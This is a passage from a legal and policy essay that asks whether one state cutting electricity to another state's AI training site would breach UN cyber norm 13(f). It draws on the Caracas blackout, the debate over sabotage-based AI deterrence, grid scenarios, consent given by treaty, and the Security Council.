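An armed conflict had probably begun, which complicates applying a peacetime norm to the blackout. Maurer notes that the memorandum says the operation "will constitute an armed conflict under international law". The law of armed conflict applies when two states' forces fight, whatever their governments call it, so Waltz's statement that there was no war does not change this. Venezuela's interior minister said that at least 100 people died.

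The law of armed conflict might well have permitted a brief power cut that hid approaching aircraft or disrupted the defence of a military base. But Venezuela's state power company, Corpoelec, accused the United States of intentionally depriving the population of essential services, in violation of the Geneva Conventions, and the country's UN ambassador, Samuel Moncada, alleged indiscriminate attacks on civilians and their property. Those complaints are stronger for an outage of a day and a half than for one of a few minutes, but the longer outages are also the ones that physical damage explains best.

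Even if the power cut was a lawful method of fighting, the United States still needed a lawful reason to use force. The norm refers to a state's obligations under international law without limiting them to the law of armed conflict, so a breach of the UN Charter is enough to violate it. On that reading, a cyber blackout in support of the raid violated norm 13(f).

The text of norm 13(f) contains no exception for armed conflict. An American lawyer could argue that governments intended it as a peacetime norm, and that once fighting starts only the law of armed conflict should determine which infrastructure a state may attack. But such an exception would let a state that unlawfully cut off a city's power avoid the norm by bombing the city at the same time.

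A cyberattack in December 2025, a few weeks before the blackout, may be a better test of the norm. It took down the website of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and reportedly suspended oil deliveries, a week after American forces had seized a tanker carrying its crude. PDVSA blamed the United States, but independent researchers have not confirmed this, according to RUSI. Because the attack came before the raid, the argument about wartime rules would be much weaker. But stopping oil cargoes less obviously impairs a service to the public than cutting power does, particularly if the oil was for export.

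### The reaction at the UN

Colombia requested the Security Council meeting of 5 January, and China and Russia supported a request from Venezuela, according to Security Council Report's *Venezuela* (2026). A United Nations summary described the members as sharply divided. Colombia and Russia called the raid an act of aggression. France, an American ally, said it went against the principle of not using force. Argentina praised Trump's decision, and Paraguay said Maduro's removal should lead to the restoration of democracy. Britain reaffirmed its commitment to international law and said it had long considered Maduro's claim to power fraudulent.

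The main statements that Just Security excerpted, including those of Venezuela, the United States, China and Russia, mention neither the blackout nor the UN cyber norms. Colombia came closest when it condemned the bombing of "civilian and military infrastructure". A delegate may have raised the norm in a passage the editors left out, but it was evidently not central to the case against the United States.

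Venezuela had good reason not to cite norm 13(f). Foreign troops had just abducted its president, so it did not need a voluntary norm to show that something was wrong. Its officials also attributed the damage to missiles, and the norm does not apply if missiles caused the whole blackout. Trump's hint about American expertise therefore supports applying the norm more than anything Venezuela said about the substations does.

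The Global Mechanism held its first full session six months later. China made a thinly veiled complaint there about American cyber capabilities, which might have been partly about Caracas but could equally have been about American military doctrine. The complaint was too general to count as an accusation that the United States had breached 13(f) in Venezuela.

### Short outages and enforcement

If the unnamed officials were right, the United States turned off electricity in a foreign capital and could turn it back on within minutes. That would be evidence that an attacker can limit how long a blackout lasts, which affects how much harm it does and therefore bears on whether it is lawful. It would not show that an attacker can do this everywhere. CyberScoop quotes Montgomery as calling Venezuela's network an easy target, poorly defended and short of money. RUSI points out that neglected systems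 may be easier to get into but also fail less predictably, which makes the effects harder to contain. A state planning a precise power cut could draw opposite lessons from Caracas, depending on whether it worried more about getting into the network or containing the effects.

Montgomery thought finding the cyber targets had probably taken months. If so, a blackout lasting minutes required a long period of hidden access to another country's networks, and the African Union would consider that access unlawful in itself.

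Calling the raid law enforcement did little to improve its legal position. The United States was enforcing its own criminal law, to which Venezuela had never agreed. In the AI case, the enforcing state would be responding to a breach of an agreement that the host state had joined, so it would have a stronger complaint. It would still need a legal basis for acting on the host's territory. The Caracas raid sets no precedent for one, because the United States never settled on an international justification that other governments could accept or reject.

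The lack of attention to the blackout also does not show that governments tolerate short power cuts. They were responding to air strikes, deaths and the seizure of a president, and many condemned the operation as a whole. The Caracas case provides no evidence of how they would have responded to a cyber operation that caused only a ten-minute outage.

The outage also had a different purpose. A few minutes of darkness can help aircraft reach a target, but an interruption that short would hardly make a government abandon an AI project. The enforcing state would probably have to keep the power off for much longer or cut it repeatedly, and either would make the operation harder to defend as brief and reversible.

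## Would cutting power to an AI project harm a service to the public?

Some strategists expect governments to sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects, and the electricity supply is an obvious target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case for this view but says little about how sabotage would affect other people who rely on the same power supply. Depending on how the site gets its electricity, a 72-hour cut could affect nobody else or leave millions of people without power.

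### Why would a state sabotage an AI project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI systems that vastly exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might develop weapons its rivals could not match, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would feel threatened in both cases, so the three expect them to try to disable the project before it succeeds. The three call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

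"Superintelligence Strategy" discusses power supplies only briefly, as one step in a series of increasingly severe measures. Spying and covert tampering come first. If those prove too weak, a state may openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or on nearby power plants. Physical attacks on data centres come later still, and the paper says these will probably be unnecessary.

They also recommend building large data centres in remote areas. Cold War planners kept missile silos away from major cities, and doing the same with data centres would keep cities out of the way of an attack on an AI project. The advice doesn't cover where the electricity comes from, though, and a data centre in the desert can draw on the same grid as a city 200 kilometres away.

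Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, comes closer to addressing the problem. It lists possible forms of sabotage, including secretly damaging a data centre's grid connection and, far more severely, missile strikes on grid infrastructure. For people who favour this kind of deterrence, Delaney suggests putting data centres in remote places "separate from critical military or civilian infrastructure", so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

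The original proposal was mainly about stopping a rival from becoming dominant rather than enforcing an agreement, but its supporters have since connected the two. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that wary rivals would accept limits on AI only if they could detect and stop violations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise describes a possible future in which countries retaliate against AI development that violates norms.

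### The critics and the reply

Much of the criticism concerns when a state would attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because neither side could tell when the other was dangerously close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that a government could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one.

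Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, raise the same problems and doubt that attacks would succeed, since developers can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere. They add that the victim may retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which would make any government hesitate before shutting down an American AI project.

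Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist with or without their proposals. They say a threshold need not be precise to deter, but they still suggest drawing one at AI systems developing their successors without human involvement. They also think sabotage is useful even if it only slows a project or forces the developer to spend money on protection.

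Their reply handles the objection about vague thresholds well, but the one about retaliation less well. They expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as the danger of superintelligence becomes clearer, but that is a prediction, and the government whose project has just lost power would be the least likely to accept sabotage. Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that threats or attacks of this kind delay AI development by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying three rough personal estimates (70%, 60% and 60%), so the figure is best read as "possible but unlikely".

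An international agreement would answer some of the criticism because it would define the limit, and inspections might show whether a project had exceeded it. The enforcing state would still have to consider whether a power cut would work and how the host state would respond.

Other strategists want to make sabotage harder. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and harden their infrastructure in case either breaks the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience and do not try to slow AI development. But according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile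 strikes would be left to deter them.

### A 1,000-megawatt site without power for three days

Suppose a company in the host state trains a model above the agreed limit at a site that draws 1,000 megawatts (MW). The enforcing state uses a cyber operation to cut the site's power for 72 hours. Nothing breaks, and the power works normally afterwards.

A site of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. That figure counts only the power available to the computing equipment, so the whole site can draw more. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a 1,000 MW site may soon be ordinary.

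The site's 1,000 MW would supply about 833,000 average American households. Each uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which over 8,760 hours is an average draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. European homes use much less, and at 0.4 kilowatts each, the same power would supply 2.5 million of them.

These figures measure how much electricity the site uses, not how many people would lose power. A host government could truthfully say that the attack had cut off enough power for 833,000 homes even if no home had lost electricity.

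The example also assumes that the site has too little backup power to keep training for three days, which may be wrong. NERC, the North American grid regulator, explains in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that data centres commonly use batteries to cover short disturbances and to give their generators time to start. If the site had enough generators and fuel, cutting its grid supply would not stop the training, but it could leave a town that shared the supply without power for three days.

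Even a successful power cut would have an uncertain effect on the project. The company would lose at least three days, or more if it had trouble restarting, but could then resume work.

### How do AI sites get their electricity?

Most data centres still depend on the public grid. In March 2026, on-site gas plants running at data centres worldwide had a combined capacity of just 2 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts. Some sites have other on-site sources, such as fuel cells, but these probably don't make up the difference.

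Developers have much bigger plans, because a grid connection can take years. Bloomberg reports that they intend to build about 114 GW of on-site gas power across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States. Elon Musk's company xAI has already set up on-site power quickly by bringing in gas generators on lorries for what was then the world's largest data centre, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

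A site with its own generators may still use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Cleanview counts 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, that plan to build their own power supply. Another firm, Occam Edge, tracks only 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, where on-site generation is the main supply. The two firms count different things, but the contrast suggests that sites fully separate from the grid will be a minority even if developers carry out their plans.

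The power plants that data center developers plan to build for themselves may not be built, and Cleanview asks in *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* how many will ever exist. Its earlier report, *Bypassing the Grid*, gives some reason to take the plans seriously, since it found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects it tracked. About three-quarters of the generating equipment it could identify runs on natural gas.

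### A power plant that serves only the site

If the site has its own plant and no other customers share it, nobody else loses electricity. The number of affected households is zero.

If the operation stops a power plant without damaging it, the norm applies only if the operation impairs a service to the public. A plant that supplies one company's computers provides no such service, so the norm does not cover the operation unless the site itself serves the public. The host could argue that power generation is a standard example of critical infrastructure, but that is not enough under the impairment clause.

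This depends on the plant being as separate as the example assumes. Suppose it also sells 200 MW to the grid, enough to supply about 167,000 American households at an average of 1.2 kilowatts each. Those households would probably keep their power if the plant stopped, because grid operators plan for the sudden loss of large generators, as NERC notes. If the enforcing state stopped the gas supply instead, it could harm the public, since the same pipeline might heat homes.

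### A substation shared with a town

Suppose the site and a nearby town get their power through the same substation, and the town uses 60 MW. That is enough for 50,000 households using an average of 1.2 kW each (60,000 kW ÷ 1.2 kW). A real town's electricity also runs shops, clinics and water pumps, so fewer than 50,000 homes would lose power, but some of the other losses would be more serious than a home losing power.

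If the enforcing state shuts down the whole substation, it clearly impairs a service to the public. The town accounts for less than 6% of the interrupted power, but the norm makes no exception for outages that mostly affect the target. The outage would closely resemble the CCDCOE's hypothetical blackout in State A.

The enforcing state would do much better to disconnect only the site, if it could, because no household would then lose power. The host could still argue that the operation stopped a service to the public, since the AI company is a customer of the public electricity company. The argument isn't frivolous, because the norm sets no minimum number of people who must be affected. But if cutting off a single industrial customer counted as impairing a service to the public, the phrase would exclude very little. The better view is that the service to the public continues as long as the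 town has power.

Even a precisely planned operation could cut the town's power by mistake. The enforcing state probably could not defend itself by saying that it had aimed only at the site, because the impairment clause is better read as not requiring intent.

### The regional grid

The third possibility is that the enforcing state can stop the site only by shutting down the grid around it. Northern Virginia, which has a large concentration of data centres, gives an idea of the scale. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation that includes preliminary findings from the electricity company Dominion, reports that demand in Dominion's area was 17,448 MW on a summer morning.

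If a 1,000 MW AI site accounted for part of that demand, everyone else would be using 16,448 MW. Much of this goes to businesses and other data centres, so dividing all of it by 1.2 kilowatts per household would overstate the number of homes. Dominion says data centres represent 27% of its previous record load, or roughly 6,800 MW. Subtracting that from the full 17,448 MW leaves about 10,650 MW. If homes use 40% of the remainder, a rough assumption based on the national pattern, they use about 4,260 MW, which at 1.2 kilowatts each is about 3.5 million households.

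The estimate could easily be off by a million, but the legal conclusion would be the same. A three-day outage on this scale would impair electricity, water, transport and health care. It would probably kill people, and so would probably also be a use of force. About 94% of the interrupted power would have gone to users other than the AI project, and many of the other data centres would switch to backup power, which most homes don't have.

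| How the site gets its power | What the operation shuts down | Other users cut off | Is a service to the public impaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant serving only the site | The plant | None | No, unless the site itself serves the public |
| Substation shared with a town | The whole substation | 60 MW, equal to 50,000 households | Yes |
| Substation shared with a town | Only the site's supply | None, if it works as planned | Probably not, unless the site itself serves the public |
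| Regional grid | The region's electricity | About 16,400 MW, including roughly 3.5 million households | Yes |

A government that wanted to comply with the norm would never choose the last of these. But it could come closer to that outcome than it planned, because disturbances spread through a grid, as one did from Germany in 2006.

### What if the site also runs AI services?

The same computers can train a new model and run existing ones for customers. A power cut could therefore interrupt a chatbot, a company's software or a system that helps hospital staff read scans, even if the site has its own power plant.

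Training an AI model is not by itself a service to the public. The norm concerns services that infrastructure provides, and nobody is using a model that is still being trained. Cutting power would delay a future product, even if millions of people would benefit from the finished model, as a company might say.

The host has a better argument if the operation interrupts existing AI services. It should not matter that customers pay for these services, because they also pay for electricity. If the host has designated the site as critical infrastructure and a hospital loses a system it depends on, the operation impairs a service to the public on any sensible reading of the norm. A public chatbot also fits the norm's wording, although other governments would be much less troubled by losing one for three days.

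The company may be able to avoid most of this harm by moving its services to another data centre. The service is not impaired if customers notice nothing, though a ten-minute wait would technically be an impairment. The hardest case is a service that cannot move because the company has no spare computers elsewhere, or because the law requires hospital data to stay in the country.

A host that expects sabotage therefore has an incentive to run hospital services at the same site as the forbidden training, which could make any power cut look like an attack on patients. The enforcing state could fairly blame the host for creating the danger, but that would not restore the service, and norm 13(f) contains no exception for dangers the host created. Delaney's advice to keep data centres apart from critical civilian infrastructure would have to apply to the work done inside a data centre as well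 as to its location.

### When a very large user suddenly disappears

Cutting power only to the AI site could still affect others, because a grid has to keep supply and demand in balance. If a large user suddenly stops drawing power, supply exceeds demand, and frequency and voltage rise. A large enough rise can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

Data centres in the eastern United States disconnected from the grid by accident on 10 July 2024. According to NERC, equipment failed on a high-voltage line at about seven in the evening. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, causing six brief disturbances in 82 seconds. Nearby data centres switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Most of it did not return for hours, because many data centres had systems that moved them to backup after three disturbances within a minute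 and kept them there until staff reconnected them by hand.

NERC does not name the state, but PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, places the event in Dominion's area. Frequency rose from the normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and settled in about four minutes. Operators had to lower the voltage, but NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. All the lost demand came from data centres, so no homes lost power. Data Center Dynamics' headline, *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, is more alarming than NERC's findings justify. NERC was worried mainly about larger events in future.

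A larger incident occurred two years later, on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power after another line failure in northern Virginia. It was the most PJM had ever seen. The first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which led to a second wave. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

These events suggest that a large grid could cope with losing the 1,000 MW site. The loss would be two-thirds the size of the 2024 event and about a quarter of the 2026 one. PJM was supplying almost 100,000 MW when the 2026 event began, so the site would have been about 1% of its demand. If operators corrected the frequency within minutes and everyone else kept their electricity, it would be hard to say that the operation had impaired a service to the public.

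Cutting power to the same site could cause serious problems in a smaller country. If the host country's total demand were 5,000 MW, demand would drop by a fifth at once, and power stations might shut down to prevent equipment damage. An operation aimed at a single customer could then cause a national blackout. The enforcing state would need to know a lot about the host's grid to rule this out, and the two Virginia events show that even grid operators can misjudge how their largest customers will behave.

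Restoring the power also carries some risk. NERC warns that large users can cause problems if they return to the grid in an uncontrolled way. The enforcing state could reduce this risk by telling the host's grid operator exactly when the cut would begin and end, but that notice would also give the company time to bring in generators.

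## Could a treaty or the Security Council authorise cutting the power?

Norm 13(f) covers only operations that breach a state's obligations under international law, so the enforcing state's simplest defence would be that the host state had agreed to the operation in advance or that the UN Security Council had authorised it. Either might make the operation lawful, even if it left a whole town without electricity.

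Consent by treaty is hypothetical for now, because no agreement limiting AI training is in force, and in late November 2026 governments did not seem close to one. UN talks in Geneva, which covered autonomous weapons rather than AI training, ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI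 proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*, but a company cannot consent on behalf of a state.

### What Article 20 requires

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rule on consent in Article 20 of its Articles on State Responsibility (UN General Assembly, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). A state that validly consents to an act by another state cannot treat that act as a wrong against it. This holds only "to the extent that the act remains within the limits of that consent". The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law.

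The consent has to come from somebody entitled to speak for the state, so permission from the AI company or a provincial governor would not be enough. It must also cover the specific act. A host that agrees to let inspectors into a data centre has not agreed to let the inspectors' government sabotage it. Consent also applies only to the state that gave it, so if the power cut spread across a border, the neighbouring country could still complain.

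A host does not consent to an operation merely by breaking the agreement. The enforcing state might also argue that the host lost its right to object by failing to perform its side of the agreement or by lacking "clean hands", but the Commission accepted neither argument as a general excuse. *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* gives the Commission's reasons and notes that tribunals have rarely applied the clean hands doctrine.

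### Can the host change its mind?

A host that consented in a treaty would probably object years later, when another state was about to cut the power. If the consent were an ordinary invitation, that objection would end it. The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its permission for Ugandan troops without any formality.

Consent in a treaty is harder to withdraw because states put it there to bind themselves later. A state can normally escape a treaty obligation only in the ways that the treaty or the general law of treaties allows, and these do not include objecting at the time of the operation. Governments have tested this idea in Cyprus and in Africa, and the results are discouraging for states that plan to rely on such consent.

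Cyprus, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom signed the Treaty of Guarantee in 1960 to protect the independence and constitutional arrangements of Cyprus. Article IV required the guarantors, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom, to consult one another if the treaty was broken. If they could not act together, each reserved "the right to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing" what the treaty had created. In July 1974 officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, and Turkey invaded five days later. Kareklas, in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, calls Article IV the strongest basis for Turkey's argument.

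Lawyers disagree about almost every part of that argument, including whether "action" includes force. If it does, the clause may be void, because a treaty cannot exempt states from a peremptory norm, a rule that overrides any conflicting agreement. A legal opinion on the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs website sets out this objection. It also disputes the claim that the Greek Cypriots signed under duress, on the grounds that unequal bargaining power is not coercion.

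In Newswire's *Dr. Kypros Chrysostomides Discusses the UK as a Guarantor*, a Cypriot lawyer argues from Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. The Security Council debated the Treaty of Guarantee in 1964 and 1974 but never ruled on it directly. The Cyprus Mail's *the influence of guarantors in cyprus talks* (2025) still described the guarantors' right to act alone as very controversial.

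Even if Article IV allowed force, Turkey did more than the article permitted. Turkish troops have stayed in northern Cyprus for over fifty years, and in 1983 the Turkish Cypriot leadership declared a separate state there, which only Turkey recognises. That is not the arrangement the treaty created. An enforcing state would have a similar problem if it kept the power off after the host had stopped the forbidden training.

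Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, but only if its Assembly of member states' leaders decides to. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) argues that every state that ratified the Act consented to forcible intervention on its own territory, even if it dislikes the result.

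Others are less sure. Amvane concludes that the Union in principle still needs the Security Council's authorisation, as the Charter requires for enforcement by regional organisations, although he allows for exceptions. *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* considers whether African practice could eventually reconcile Article 4(h) with the peremptory ban on force, and finds it "not at all certain" that the law has developed to that point.

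The African Union has come close to using the clause once. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused them. Burundi refused, although it had ratified the Act, and the following month the Assembly declined to send the force. That was a political choice rather than a legal ruling, but if a government plans to rely on old consent, its allies are likely to take the host's current objection into account.

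### Consent to force, and to less than force

Most of the disagreement over Cyprus and the African Union is about force. Under Article 26 of the Commission's articles, consent cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, and lawyers generally count at least the ban on aggression among those norms. Defenders of treaty consent reply that force does not breach the ban if the territorial state has agreed to it, which is why governments can invite foreign troops to help fight rebels. This reply is convincing when the government wants the troops there, but less so when it is resisting them, because the ban exists to protect states from unwanted force.

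A treaty is therefore a much stronger legal basis for a narrow operation than for a large one. If the enforcing state disconnected only the AI site for 72 hours and damaged nothing, it probably would not be using force. The host's complaint would be about sovereignty or intervention, and states can waive such complaints by treaty, as they do when they accept foreign inspectors. A later objection by the host should not matter much unless it had properly withdrawn from the treaty.

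If the operation blacked out a region and people died, an old treaty clause would be a weak defence. A government's consent also would not clearly defeat any human rights claims its inhabitants had.

### What do the draft agreements permit?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence, has published the most detailed draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (individual calculations), slightly fewer than developers had used for models near the leading edge in August 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and repeat this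 in the conference version published in July 2026.

Article XII of the draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions expressly include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development". Under Article II, the parties must assume that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at building superintelligence. The company in the worked case would therefore meet the condition by exceeding the limit, even if it did not intend to build superintelligence.

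A single party can decide to act, but the operation must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, though it can delay this for security reasons. The other parties promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents these provisions as an alternative to military conflict.

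Article XII is a much better statement of consent than the Cyprus clause. It names cyber operations and military action, limits their purpose and specifies when they must end. A host state that had ratified it would find it hard to claim that it had not expected sabotage.

But the host could dispute whether it had agreed to an attack on its electricity supply. The draft counts power supplies as "AI hardware", along with chips and cooling equipment, and it allows parties to disable assets that directly enable AI development. Those words fit equipment at the site and arguably a power plant that serves nothing else, but they fit a public substation poorly and a regional grid hardly at all.

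The draft also requires parties to limit harm to civilians and to "essential services, wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The enforcing state could read this as permission to cut off a town's power if it had no other way to stop the site. The host would answer that it had agreed to the sabotage of an AI project, not to a blackout for 50,000 households. The host has the better argument, because a state's consent to harming its own population ought to be explicit. Drafters could settle the question by listing the infrastructure that parties may not disrupt.

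After an operation, the draft's Executive Council reviews whether it was justified. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. Article XII of an earlier version, on the website for the MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report to a conference of all the parties, which would at least have given smaller states a chance to object.

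Scher and colleagues offer several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyber operation, which reportedly destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. These are good evidence that states sometimes attack programmes they fear, but poor precedents for consent, because Iran had never agreed by treaty to let other states attack its nuclear sites.

Other proposals are much more cautious. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets the same limit on training but has states report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council and settle disputes peacefully. The proposed treaty's enforcement articles do not mention foreign cyber operations or force. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests referring serious violations to a multilateral body, which could lead to export controls and loss of access to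 shared computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) studies the technical means of verifying and enforcing an agreement and leaves aside questions of law and sovereignty. A state that joined an agreement based on any of these proposals would not have consented to another state cutting its power.

### States outside the agreement

MIRI's Article XII also permits operations against states that never joined. The treaty cannot count as those states' consent, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it. The United States and China could promise each other not to complain about an operation in a third country, but they could not waive that country's right to complain.

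Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty says that countries outside the treaty may not, without supervision, own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. The parties could lawfully pursue that policy by refusing to sell the chips, but an agreement among themselves could not make a non-party's power grid a lawful target.

A state that joins and then leaves is a harder case. The draft requires it to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. The state remains subject to Protective Actions even after it leaves. It accepted that clause when it joined, and a treaty can provide that some obligations outlast withdrawal, so the enforcing state would have an argument that the clause still applies.

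The precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, Security Council Resolution 1718, does not help much. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Council does not need the target's consent to impose sanctions.

### Could the host disconnect the site itself?

An agreement could avoid most of these problems by making the host state cut the power. MIRI's draft comes close to this. If inspectors cannot verify what a site's chips are doing, Article VII requires the site to turn them off and inspectors to check that they stay off. Under Article IV, a party that discovers a training run above the limit must report it and halt it. Miotti's draft requires states to prepare emergency plans for stopping a run quickly and to test those plans regularly.

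The host's own officials could cut the site's power without a foreign cyber operation or hidden access to the grid arranged beforehand. They could disconnect the site without cutting off the neighbouring town, warn any hospital that used the site's computers, and prepare the grid for the loss of a 1,000 MW customer. The host would be carrying out its own treaty obligation on its own territory, so no other government would have to defend an operation under norm 13(f).

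The treaty would need careful wording. Article IV of MIRI's draft says that a party that discovers a forbidden run must "halt this training run", but doesn't specify that the run must be on that party's territory. The surrounding text deals with runs inside a party's own jurisdiction, and the sentence is surely meant to cover only those, but an enforcing state could quote it as an instruction to stop a run abroad. The clause also sets no deadline. A better one might give the host state 24 hours to disconnect the site, the same time the draft gives a state to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

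A government that secretly supports the project will not want to switch it off, but the clause would make that government's breach easier to prove. Other states could quickly establish whether the host had disconnected the site when the agreement required it, whereas they might argue for months about how many calculations a training run had used.

MIRI's draft also mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install "mutual killswitches" in each other's clusters. A host that accepted such a device would have given very specific consent. Using it would not affect anyone's electricity, but it would interrupt any hospital service running on the same chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that hardware-based enforcement does not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

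### What would the Security Council have to decide?

The Security Council can authorise an operation to which the host state has never consented. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It could do so even if no AI agreement had been broken, and a broken agreement would not be enough by itself. The Council would have to conclude that the AI project endangered international peace, perhaps because its developers might lose control of the system or because the host state could use it against other countries.

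The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Council has interpreted the term broadly. The Council applied it to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004 and to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. It could do the same for a dangerous AI project if enough of its members agreed.

Article 41 then allows measures that do not involve armed force. Its examples include interrupting trade, transport and communications. Electricity is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Council could certainly tell the host's neighbours to stop selling it power. A cyber operation inside the host's territory would be more unusual, because the Council generally uses Article 41 to stop other states from dealing with the target state. The text does not rule out such an operation as long as it does not involve armed force.

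Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces when measures under Article 41 would be inadequate. An enforcing state that expected to black out a region, with deaths likely, would need authority to use force. The Council usually gives this by authorising "all necessary measures", as it did for Libya in 2011. Such wording would cover a power cut, but it could also cover an airstrike on the data centre. A narrower resolution could name the site, set an end date and protect supplies to homes and hospitals, and an operation that kept to those terms would be lawful.

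States that relied on a doubtful mandate have faced objections. In 1998 the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. They cited earlier Council resolutions, which Russia and China did not accept as authority. Scher and colleagues also list this bombing among their precedents, but it mainly shows why an enforcing state should get a new and explicit resolution.

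### The veto

A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Two of the five, the United States and China, are the leading AI powers and therefore the most likely hosts of an AI project that such an operation would target. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement, so either government could lawfully veto an operation against its own country's project.

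A permanent member could also use its veto to protect an ally. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that in the nuclear regime, states with a veto can shield themselves or their allies from referral and sanctions, and recommends that AI institutions include safeguards against this. The permanent members could promise in an AI treaty not to veto resolutions enforcing it. But the Charter gives them the veto, so a veto cast in breach of that promise would still block the resolution.

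The Council would be more useful against a host that none of the five permanent members wanted to protect. North Korea was in that position in 2006, when the Council voted unanimously for sanctions, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The five might stay united for longer over an AI system that they all believed could escape human control, since it would threaten each of them. But the host would presumably insist that its safeguards were good enough, and any permanent member that believed this, or claimed to, could veto action.

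If the project were in the United States or China, the Council could act only if the host did not veto the resolution. A host willing to allow that could disconnect the site itself.

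## Could a state cut the power without such authority?

Suppose the host state joined the AI agreement but never accepted foreign sabotage, and the Security Council has not authorised it. The enforcing state would have to argue either that cutting the power broke no rule of international law, or that the law excused the breach. The possible excuses are countermeasures, necessity and self-defence, and the state would have to show that it met the conditions for any excuse it relied on.

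### Could the operation be lawful without an excuse?

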